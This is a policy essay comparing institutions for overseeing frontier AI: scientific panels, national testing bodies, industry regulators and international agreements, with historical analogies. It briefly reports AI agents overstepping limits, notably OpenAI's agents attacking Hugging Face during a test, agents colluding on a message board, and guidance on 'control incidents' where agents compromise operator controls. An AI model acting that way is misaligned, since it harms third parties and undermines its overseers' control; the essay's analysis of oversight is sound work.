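IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that the British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute help to run it, and a team of more than 30 people writes it under Bengio. Outside specialists review early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, advisers nominated by governments, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept. Governments therefore can't remove sentences they dislike, as they could try to do at the climate panel, but they also haven't formally accepted the text.

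The process draws on people who disagree, including Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan and Hinton as senior advisers. The writers also mark references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see how much a chapter relies on them.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues are fairly open about how uneven the evidence is. They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for software vulnerabilities. For risks that depend on future abilities, they rely on modelling, laboratory experiments and theory. They present four OECD scenarios for progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration, rather than a single forecast. They also narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because a United Nations panel was going to cover the broader range of issues.

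### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, and their three-year term began on 12 February 2026, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The members serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions from any government. Two are American and two are Chinese. Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, co-chair the panel.

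The panel must publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any, and it can add shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Its mandate excludes military AI, so its members also leave out chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, such as a state using AI to design a weapon.

The UN's scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). Its members wrote the preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They agree that AI is gradually reducing the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but write that the extent of this risk remains poorly understood. They also found little evidence on whether existing governance measures work. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every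 point.

Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, reports that the two chairs described the text as a common baseline for governments. At the launch, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). In Pielke's terms, the panel acted as an arbiter and Guterres as an advocate. This division of labour is sensible as long as the public can tell the panel's view from Guterres's, but a headline about "the UN" can easily obscure the difference.

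Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a third assessment, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. Contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh find that misuse, false information and damage to critical systems already cause harm, but that researchers don't sufficiently understand what could trigger a catastrophe. They recommend measures such as testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment.

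Three assessments with different sponsors thus agree that the evidence on catastrophic risk is thin, but they are less independent than their different sponsors suggest. Bengio leads two of them. Two of his senior advisers on the safety report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, and a third, Ya-Qin Zhang, contributed to the World Internet Conference's assessment. The UN panel also cites the safety report. This resembles the expert networks Haas describes. It helps to spread common standards between rival countries, but it may also spread the experts' mistakes.

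### The EU panel that can raise an alarm

The European Commission has given scientists a more direct role. In June 2026 it appointed 60 independent experts to support enforcement of the AI Act (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), they serve for two years, publish their interests, and may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from the EU or its close partners, such as Norway.

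Their strongest power is the "qualified alert". To raise one after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, members would have had to name a contact at OpenAI, describe the facts and give reasons to suspect either a concrete risk at EU level or that the model met the law's conditions for systemic risk. The alert would probably have had to concern GPT-5.6 Sol, the only one of the two models already on sale. At least 31 of the 60 members would have had to vote for it.

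After an alert, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and ask for changes (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). It doesn't have to do any of this, because the law provides only that it "may exercise" its powers (European Commission, *Article 90*). The alert gives officials a reason to look and leaves a record if they don't, but a majority of the panel can't make them act.

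The members can also ask for a company's unpublished information, which the other panels have no right to do. The request needs the support of a third of the panel, and the AI Office can refuse it. If the AI Office agrees, only the few members assigned to the task see the documents, so most of the panel would presumably vote on an alert without having read them. The Commission pays members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation doesn't provide pay for alerts that members start themselves, so overworked members may well decide not to start one.

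| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The chair and his team; governments nominate advisers | The General Assembly | The European Commission |
| Ties to companies | Company staff review drafts | Some members come from companies | No job or contract that could affect independence |
| Right to unpublished information | None | None | Can ask, and the AI Office can refuse |
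| What follows from a finding | Governments decide | Governments discuss it at a yearly UN meeting | The Commission may open an inquiry |

### Asilomar and the recombinant DNA committee

The best-known success of scientific advice on a new technology began with scientists worried about their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking everyone to stop certain kinds of research until scientists had assessed the danger. Laboratories in many countries seem to have complied.

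About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They had almost no data on the dangers of recombinant DNA, but they agreed to resume most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits.

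The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of American medical research, had already set up a committee on recombinant DNA. Its members began drafting rules as soon as the meeting ended, and the NIH issued them in June 1976. The NIH could enforce this advice by withdrawing grants from universities that broke the rules. The committee also reviewed individual experiments and loosened the rules as evidence came in. In one test, reported in 1979, NIH researchers exposed mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and the mice rarely or never became infected. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

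As far as anyone knows, none of the accidents that the scientists feared happened. This doesn't prove that the precautions worked, because the danger may always have been small. The better argument for Asilomar is that its advice was easy to reverse once researchers knew more. The rules did burden some researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. Its rival Genentech used chemically synthesized DNA, which the rules restricted less, and succeeded first.

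The scientists at Asilomar also set their own agenda and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had decided to impose the pause and to lift it. The government later added non-scientists to the NIH committee, which went on to discuss proposed gene therapy trials in public.

The committee still depended on what researchers told it. In 1999 an 18-year-old volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH then found that researchers running trials with the type of virus used in his trial had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events.

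A meeting of AI researchers modelled on Asilomar would have less power to restrict dangerous work. The biologists at Asilomar could name the dangerous experiments, and most of them needed public grants. Frontier AI developers fund their own research and can't list in advance which training runs will produce dangerous abilities. Unless a government can withhold something they need, a voluntary pause would last only as long as every competitor kept to it.

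### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from person to person. The NIH had helped fund both projects.

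The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to read the two papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication. In January 2012 leading flu researchers began a pause on this type of experiment, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year.

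In February the World Health Organization convened a group of mostly flu specialists, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. *Nature* printed the first in May and *Science* the second in June.

Some of the reasons for the reversal were good. The revised papers were clearer, and Fouchier explained that most of the ferrets infected through the air had survived. The details could also help health workers spot dangerous changes in wild viruses, and officials had found no workable way to share them only with the scientists who needed them. But Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and the speakers to produce that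 result. The evidence is inconclusive on whether he was right. But flu specialists and biosecurity experts tended to take opposite views of the same papers, so whoever picked the committee had a large influence on the advice.

The board's late start limited it more than the reversal did. By the time its members read the papers, the viruses existed and many scientists had heard about the methods. In 2014 the United States paused funding for some experiments of this kind, and from 2017 it reviewed such proposals before deciding whether to fund them. Experts who first see an AI model a week before its release are in much the same position as the board, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

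### Shared facts without the power to act

Scientific advice can work across borders where enforcement can't. Chinese and American scientists signed the same UN text, although their governments had disagreed over whether to appoint the panel. The weak point is that the United States, the country with the most at stake, voted against appointing it. According to the United Nations, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. The safety report's list of nominating governments also includes China but not the United States. American officials can still read both reports, and American companies commented on one of them, but officials can more easily dismiss the results of a process they never agreed to.

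Scientific advice also costs little. The climate panel runs on several million Swiss francs a year because its authors work unpaid, and an AI panel does not delay any products. This makes advice attractive to a government that wants to appear to be acting. A minister can postpone a decision for a year by commissioning a report, even if officials already know enough to decide.

Large assessments are slow for a field that moves as fast as AI. The 2026 safety report covers evidence published before December 2025, and by April Anthropic had held back a model because of its hacking ability. Two brief updates between the report's first and second editions were meant to shorten this gap, and the UN panel's thematic briefs could do the same. But working faster can mean consulting fewer people beforehand. To produce its first report in three months, the panel left wider consultation with outside experts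 until afterwards.

Pressure for consensus can hide the most worrying possibilities. In 2007 the climate panel projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out faster ice loss from Greenland and Antarctica, which scientists didn't understand well enough to agree on. The panel said so, but many readers remembered only the numbers. Most of the risk from frontier AI may be poorly understood. Advisers can reduce the problem by publishing the range of individual estimates or a divided vote. Officials learned more from the 12 to 6 split on Fouchier's paper than they would have from a consensus statement.

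Limited access to developers' data is harder for a panel to fix. In its July report, the UN panel warned that interacting AI agents may collude. OpenAI's June alert about its agents' message board came four days before the report. The scientists were right about the general danger but couldn't have known about the alert, because they work mainly from published research. They acknowledge that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Government testing institutes can examine some models directly, and if they can publish their results, the next assessment would have better evidence.

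Advisers also can't make anyone act on their findings, and for good reason, since voters can't remove a scientist. A legislature can still make advice harder to ignore. If the AI Act required the Commission to answer each alert publicly within, say, 30 days, officials would still decide what to do but would have to explain their decision. Canada's endangered species law suggests that such a requirement needs careful drafting. Its nine-month deadline for acting on a scientific committee's assessment starts only when the cabinet formally receives the assessment, and governments have sometimes delayed that step for years.

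## Who should test frontier models, and with what powers?

A testing body can examine an unreleased model directly, whereas scientific panels mostly read what companies publish. Security officials, regulators and scientists all want the test results. The institution that employs the testers usually decides which dangers they look for, who sees the findings first and whether anyone else sees them. The choice of institution therefore does much to determine whether security, regulation or scientific advice becomes the leading framework.

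### The American and British testers

CAISI, the American testing body, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement. The Biden administration set it up in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute without legislation, so a commerce secretary can change its mission or replace its director. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill, approved by a House committee in June, that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding.

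CAISI is very small, with roughly 30 staff and about 30 million dollars in total funding since 2024, according to Rasser. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* gives a consistent figure of 10 million dollars a year.

Companies give CAISI access voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what an attacker would gain by getting past them. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations seems to include some done after release, so it doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release. CAISI can test models whose weights are public, such as the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, without anyone's permission.

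The Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, dropping the word "safety", and rewrote its job. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the testers concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". They also assess foreign models for hidden weaknesses and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". CAISI became CAISSI in autumn 2026. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that Trump had ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

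Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and also has no statutory basis. It has a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 leading models. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times CAISI's, and Rasser at about ten times. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and they created a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It kept its research on loss of control, so the change affected its secondary work more than its main work.

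Neither body can demand a model or stop a release. Both depend on developers who find it useful to cooperate.

### A standards agency or a security agency

OpenAI wants to keep CAISI, the American tester, where it is and make it much stronger. Under the blueprint it published on 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed his executive order, Congress would make CAISI permanent, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet member. CAISI would get classified computers and the power to hire quickly at competitive pay. Once it had enough staff, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release.

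A standards agency is well suited to employing people who design tests, since NIST routinely publishes methods so that others can repeat them. It is less suited to employing people who know how to build weapons or how foreign spies operate, and CAISI has to borrow them from other agencies.

Under Trump's June order, the NSA decides which models have dangerous hacking abilities. The administration set up a review process in early August, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026), but has not explained how it works. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, says in the podcast discussion *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that many in the industry consider the "voluntary" review mandatory in practice.

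According to 杨's *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report, OpenAI made major changes to GPT-5.6 Sol in June at the government's request, even though it thought the government's response was out of proportion to the risk.

Nguyen also gives the best reason for including security officials from the start. He expects them to demand control after the first serious attack with an AI model, and a testing body with no place for them wouldn't survive the crisis. But he and two co-authors have also warned that a badly designed body could become a "bespoke intelligence community subsidiary". A compromise would be a civilian body that runs most tests openly and sends the few that need weapons secrets to cleared staff.

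### An independent agency

Rasser proposes an agency with its own statute, built around CAISI. Each frontier model would go through a 30-day review before release, with outside validation and written findings. He expects little delay because much of this would overlap with testing developers already do. If someone reported an urgent danger in a model already on sale, the agency could open a 72-hour emergency review, then issue a temporary order. It would have 30 days to produce a written determination, and the order would lapse if it missed that deadline.

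The remedy would depend on the finding:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A fix, and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people with harmful aims | Release on conditions, with narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, classified review and involvement of other agencies |

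Developers test their own models for months, but Rasser argues that 72 hours would be enough for an emergency review because the agency would check one specific claim against results it already held from the earlier review. If the agency had existed when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 on Friday 12 June, an emergency review opened that evening would have ended on Monday. Officials could have spent the weekend running Amazon's technique on older public models. A temporary order could still have lasted up to 30 days, longer than the 18 days of the actual controls. The benefits would have been milder remedies, independent checking and published reasons more than speed.

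In Rasser's scheme the government carries the burden of proof, so a restriction can't continue without a validated finding, whereas in drug approval the developer carries the burden. The difference matters most when knowledge is scarce. A laboratory trial of whether a model helps beginners make a virus would take longer than a 30-day review, so Rasser's rule would let the developer release the model before the results were in, while the drug rule wouldn't. His rule makes sense for jailbreaks, which testers can check in days, but it's risky for an ability that could lead to an epidemic.

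Rasser would have Congress fund the agency rather than fund it through industry fees, and cites proposals for $100 million a year. He also proposes fixed, staggered terms for its leaders to protect it from politics. Fixed terms may protect leaders less than they used to. In March 2025 Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law limiting such removals, and the Supreme Court allowed one of the dismissals to stand while it considered the case.

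### An industry body under government supervision

Stockbrokers in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that they pay for and have to join. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms, fines them and can ban people from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules.

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body for AI, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped draft the plan. 杨 adds that industry would fund the body and the SEC would supervise it, although it was unclear which tests the body would run or what the SEC would do.

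Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, had published his own version a few days earlier. The body's board would include independent experts and representatives of developers who release their models openly. Companies would supply the money and computing power, and the most advanced developers would have to submit new models for review before selling them. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological dangers. It could also start a coordinated slowdown of AI development. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all praised the idea.

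Industry-run bodies are attractive because industry has the money, the computers and most of the experts. Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief AI adviser, says in the podcast that such bodies have worked in other complex fields where laws were immature. A good example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspectors visit plants and report to the companies' chief executives. Each company knew that another accident anywhere could close all their reactors. But electricity companies mostly served separate areas and could share safety lessons without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete directly. A government regulator also backed the nuclear institute.

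Self-regulators miss things too. FINRA and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, though the SEC also missed it.

Other companies worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told CNBC that a small group of AI companies shouldn't set them for everybody. Rivals who agree on when to release products can also break competition law, so the body would probably need an act of Congress. By mid-September Trump and several of his allies were again resisting new controls. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Bessent himself told a House committee that month that the large laboratories must not achieve "regulatory capture".

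### Licensed and embedded evaluators

In 2025 Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked briefly in the Trump White House, proposed that the government license several private bodies to oversee AI developers. A developer could choose one, follow its standards and receive a certificate that protected it from many lawsuits over what its customers did with the model. If the government found that a body had been careless, it could withdraw the licence, and every developer certified by that body would lose its protection.

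SB 813, a California bill from the same year, proposed a similar plan. The attorney general would have designated the private bodies, and a certified developer would have had a defence against some claims for injury or damage. The bill stalled in committee.

Both schemes require less government expertise than government testing would, but they give developers a reason to look for a lenient certifier. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many securities with the highest rating later failed. Legal protection also weakens the incentive that liability gives developers to make their models safe even if a certificate is wrong. Bessent told the House committee that holding developers liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety.

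The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes dealing with the payment problem by having a separate organisation accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic (2026) suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund or with government money, and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers in high-stakes cases. Congress considered random assignment for credit ratings in 2010 and asked the SEC to study it, but the SEC never adopted it.

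In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access". Evaluators working inside a company could notice problems that a test of the finished model wouldn't reveal, such as the ignored alert about OpenAI's agents in June. But the Associated Press notes that companies can still limit evaluators' access or end the arrangement. Banks in the United States can't send away the government examiners who have worked on their premises for decades. Even so, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned in 2009 found its examiners too deferential to the banks. An evaluator who needs the company's goodwill to keep working there would be under more pressure to defer.

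The proposals differ most on what happens after a bad result.

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses its leaders | What it may see | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | Congress, through NIST | The commerce secretary | What developers agree to show | No |
| NSA review under the June order | Congress, through the intelligence budget | The president, with the Senate | A model's cyber abilities, if the developer agrees | No |
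| CAISI under OpenAI's blueprint | Congress | The administration | The most capable models before release | No |
| Rasser's agency | Congress | Fixed, staggered terms | Frontier models, for 30 days | Yes, within limits that courts review |
| Treasury's plan | Industry | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Hassabis's body | Industry | A board with independent experts | New models from the leading developers | Review must come before sale |
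| Licensed evaluators (Ball, SB 813) | Developers, through fees | The private body itself, under a state licence | What its standards require | No, but it can refuse a certificate |
| Evaluators under Anthropic's framework | Developers, or a shared fund | The evaluator itself, possibly under licence | Unredacted risk reports and the most capable models | No, but a government agency could act on their findings |

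### Should anyone be able to stop a release?

OpenAI proposes that CAISI "conduct evaluations and recommend mitigations", with no power to approve or block releases. The developer would decide, but it would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), in a close reading of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, says this makes a "mandatory" evaluation closer to an advisory one. She also shows that the deadline rule fails when CAISI is overloaded, because it would miss more deadlines and more models would be released untested. She suggests a limited extension instead. She concedes that denying one official the power to stop a product is a legitimate aim. But publishing a warning doesn't prevent a catastrophe, and liability applies only after one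 has happened.

Anthropic thinks there should eventually be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, and it sets out several options. A government agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrects a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. Under the narrowest option, the agency could act only if a report or evaluation was missing, the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, the evaluator lacked enough time or access, or the developer or evaluator found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might also have to sue instead of issuing an order. In an emergency it could impose temporary measures, which would lapse unless a court upheld them.

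These limits address a legitimate fear that an agency with broad discretion could punish a company the president disliked, as critics suspected in June. But the last of the four violations gives private evaluators a great deal of power. If an evaluator found no significant risk and the agency's own scientists disagreed, the agency couldn't act on their view. Whoever chooses the evaluator may therefore largely decide whether government can intervene, so random assignment is more important than Anthropic suggests by listing it as optional.

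OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than their headline positions suggest. Both want compulsory testing by someone outside the company, published results and more government capacity. Anthropic also accepts that policymakers could begin with a lighter version. But OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks, and Anthropic would allow this only if the federal regime were at least as strong as Anthropic's own strongest proposals. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before CAISI was ready to replace them.

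The June shutdown weakens the argument that denying the tester the power to block models protects companies. CAISI had no such power, and the government still used export law to block two models before any findings were public. A narrow blocking power, with deadlines and judicial review, would probably constrain officials more than leaving them to improvise.

### When one agency promotes and polices

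In 1954 the US Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging civilian nuclear power and keeping it safe. Reactors need emergency cooling in case a pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970, most of the emergency water never reached the simulated core. The commission issued interim rules and went on licensing reactors. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were cautious enough. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and promotion.

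The split removed the conflict of interest but didn't guarantee competence. A reactor at Three Mile Island melted down four years after the new commission opened, and a presidential inquiry found serious failings in the commission's safety oversight. Other critics complain that an agency responsible only for safety is blamed for accidents but not for delays. The commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that.

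CAISI has a similar conflict today. The same staff test American models, defend American companies against foreign regulation and work towards American "dominance" of international standards. A published finding that an American model is dangerous would help a foreign regulator who wanted to restrict it. Nobody has shown that CAISI has softened a result for this reason, but its mandate creates the conflict, and Congress could remove that conflict without building a new agency. Britain's institute has a milder conflict because it belongs to a department that also promotes the AI industry.

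### When the tester can't check the spies

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods of producing them. One, called Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, which NIST consults on cryptography.

The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number, *s*. In each round it multiplies *Q* by *s* to make its output, and *P* by *s* to make the next secret number. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out a possible trapdoor. Whoever chose the points could have picked them so that *P* = *dQ* and kept *d* secret. An attacker who knew *d* could multiply an output, *sQ*, by *d* to get *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and so every later output. The method hides a small part of each output, but a computer can quickly try the 65,536 possibilities. Nobody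 else could feasibly work out *d* from the two points.

The NSA had supplied the points. Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported in September 2013 that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and later withdrew it. Outside experts who reviewed the affair for NIST recommended that it hire more cryptographers and rely less on the NSA's judgement.

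NIST needed the NSA's expertise and still does. The NSA can also use secret knowledge to protect people. In the 1970s outsiders suspected it of planting a weakness in an earlier encryption standard, but the standard turned out to resist an attack that wasn't yet publicly known. The NSA did favour a shorter key, however, which made the standard easier to break by brute force. The problem in 2006 was that NIST relied on an agency with its own interests and lacked enough experts to challenge it. Two outsiders, Shumow and Ferguson, found the flaw within about a year because the standard was public. Under the June order, the NSA's test for AI models and its threshold are classified, so outsiders can't check them in the same way.

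### Staff, capture and politics

A credible testing body needs staff whom AI companies pay very well. OpenAI proposes quick hiring and temporary tours of duty in government, and Rasser would add special pay scales and staff on loan from the NSA and national laboratories. Khan points out that fast hiring doesn't close the gap in pay, and that a good testing body will have to employ people from the companies it tests. She recommends rules on when these staff must recuse themselves and how long they must wait before returning to those companies. Governments can recruit such people. The chief scientist of Britain's institute, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

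Khan also questions whether the United States needs a new industry of private assessors. Governments use them when there are too many products to inspect themselves, but there are only about five leading American developers. If each released four covered models a year and each review took 30 days, only one or two models would be under review at a time on average, though releases tend to come in clusters. Publicly employed testers would also not depend on fees from the companies they examine.

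Even a trusted official tester can mislead people. Tabassi worries that the public hears "safe" when a tester says that a model has "passed". She also argues that AI testers have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time", whereas drug regulators inherited an accepted method. The history of drug regulation is more encouraging for AI testers than she allows, because American regulators helped to establish the standard of proof while already using their powers. In 1938, Congress began requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, ten years ahead of the randomised trial that made the method famous.

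Political control is the more immediate problem for CAISI. In April, the administration dismissed a new director within days, according to the Associated Press. Stanciuc reported in July that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has since filled in. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Some think this could bring the testers more money and attention, while others fear officials will alter or bury the findings.

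By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes guidance that CAISI did issue, jointly with the NSA and the cyber defence agency CISA, on 16 October. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and it also covers near misses. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, which California's reporting law did not. But the guidance is voluntary, and advice on handling incidents doesn't replace test results.

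Several proposals would make findings harder to suppress. Rasser wants every review to produce unclassified findings, with regular audits by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Anthropic wants evaluators to be free to publish their criticisms, apart from confidential information, and the same standard to apply to every developer with equally capable models. A duty to publish would help less with tests involving weapons secrets, where even a summary may have to be vague. For those, CAISI could give its full results to a second group of cleared scientists outside the administration, who could at least tell Congress whether the public summary was accurate.

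## Which frameworks can work between countries?

A testing body with full legal powers at home has none over a developer abroad. Suppose the United States barred American companies from releasing any model that could guide a beginner through making a virus, and a foreign company published the weights of a comparable model eight months later. Anyone in the United States could download it, so the American rule would have delayed access to such a model by eight months. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even within the country that adopts it, because AI products and their harmful effects cross borders.

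A national regulator can rely on courts and police, but nobody can fine the American or Chinese government. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries can veto them. An agreement between the two lasts only as long as both prefer keeping it to breaking it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and gives two reasons for such agreements. Competition may lead states to neglect safety, and inspectors would need help from several countries because the supply chain for AI chips is global.

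### The proposed institutions

Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international bodies could perform and judged how far each would serve aims such as safer development and less dangerous rivalry. They thought only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips would clearly help reduce rivalry, and that monitoring would be very difficult between hostile powers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out in more detail how the stricter institutions might operate.

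| Proposal | Proposed by | Precedent | Framework it extends | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Ho and colleagues | The climate panel | Scientific advice | Little research to assess, and political pressure |
| AI Safety Project | Ho and colleagues | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Scientific advice, by producing evidence | Companies may not give access to their models |
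| International AI Agency | Belfield | The nuclear inspectorate | Regulation | States may refuse inspections |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Belfield | The nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Security | It works only while few firms can make the chips |
| Allied public-private partnership | Belfield | Joint defence projects | Security | Rivals may see a bid for dominance |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Ho and colleagues | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | None of the three | Useful models can also help attackers |

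The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the nuclear inspectorate. Governments declare their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check the declarations by taking samples and installing cameras and seals. If the findings don't match the declarations, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

Under Belfield's plan, governments would first regulate their own developers. A company would have to notify its government before a very large training run, and might later need permission. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how data centres use their chips, and could also send mathematical challenges to chips at random, since a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The International AI Agency would then check the national systems, starting with joint tests by government institutes and moving on to trial inspections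 of data centres.

Inspectors can miss secret programmes if they visit only the sites that governments declare. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later gained wider rights to visit undeclared places, but only in countries that agree to them. Belfield argues that a frontier AI training run is hard to hide. He expects that by 2030 the largest could need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people.

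That advantage may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If electricity use fell at the same rate, a model that needed five gigawatts in 2030 would need 50 megawatts in 2034, which many ordinary data centres could supply. It would be much easier for inspectors to detect the first country to build a dangerous model than the fifth. Chip monitoring also covers only part of the danger, because it measures how much computing a country does. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and an inspector looking for undeclared training runs would have found nothing wrong.

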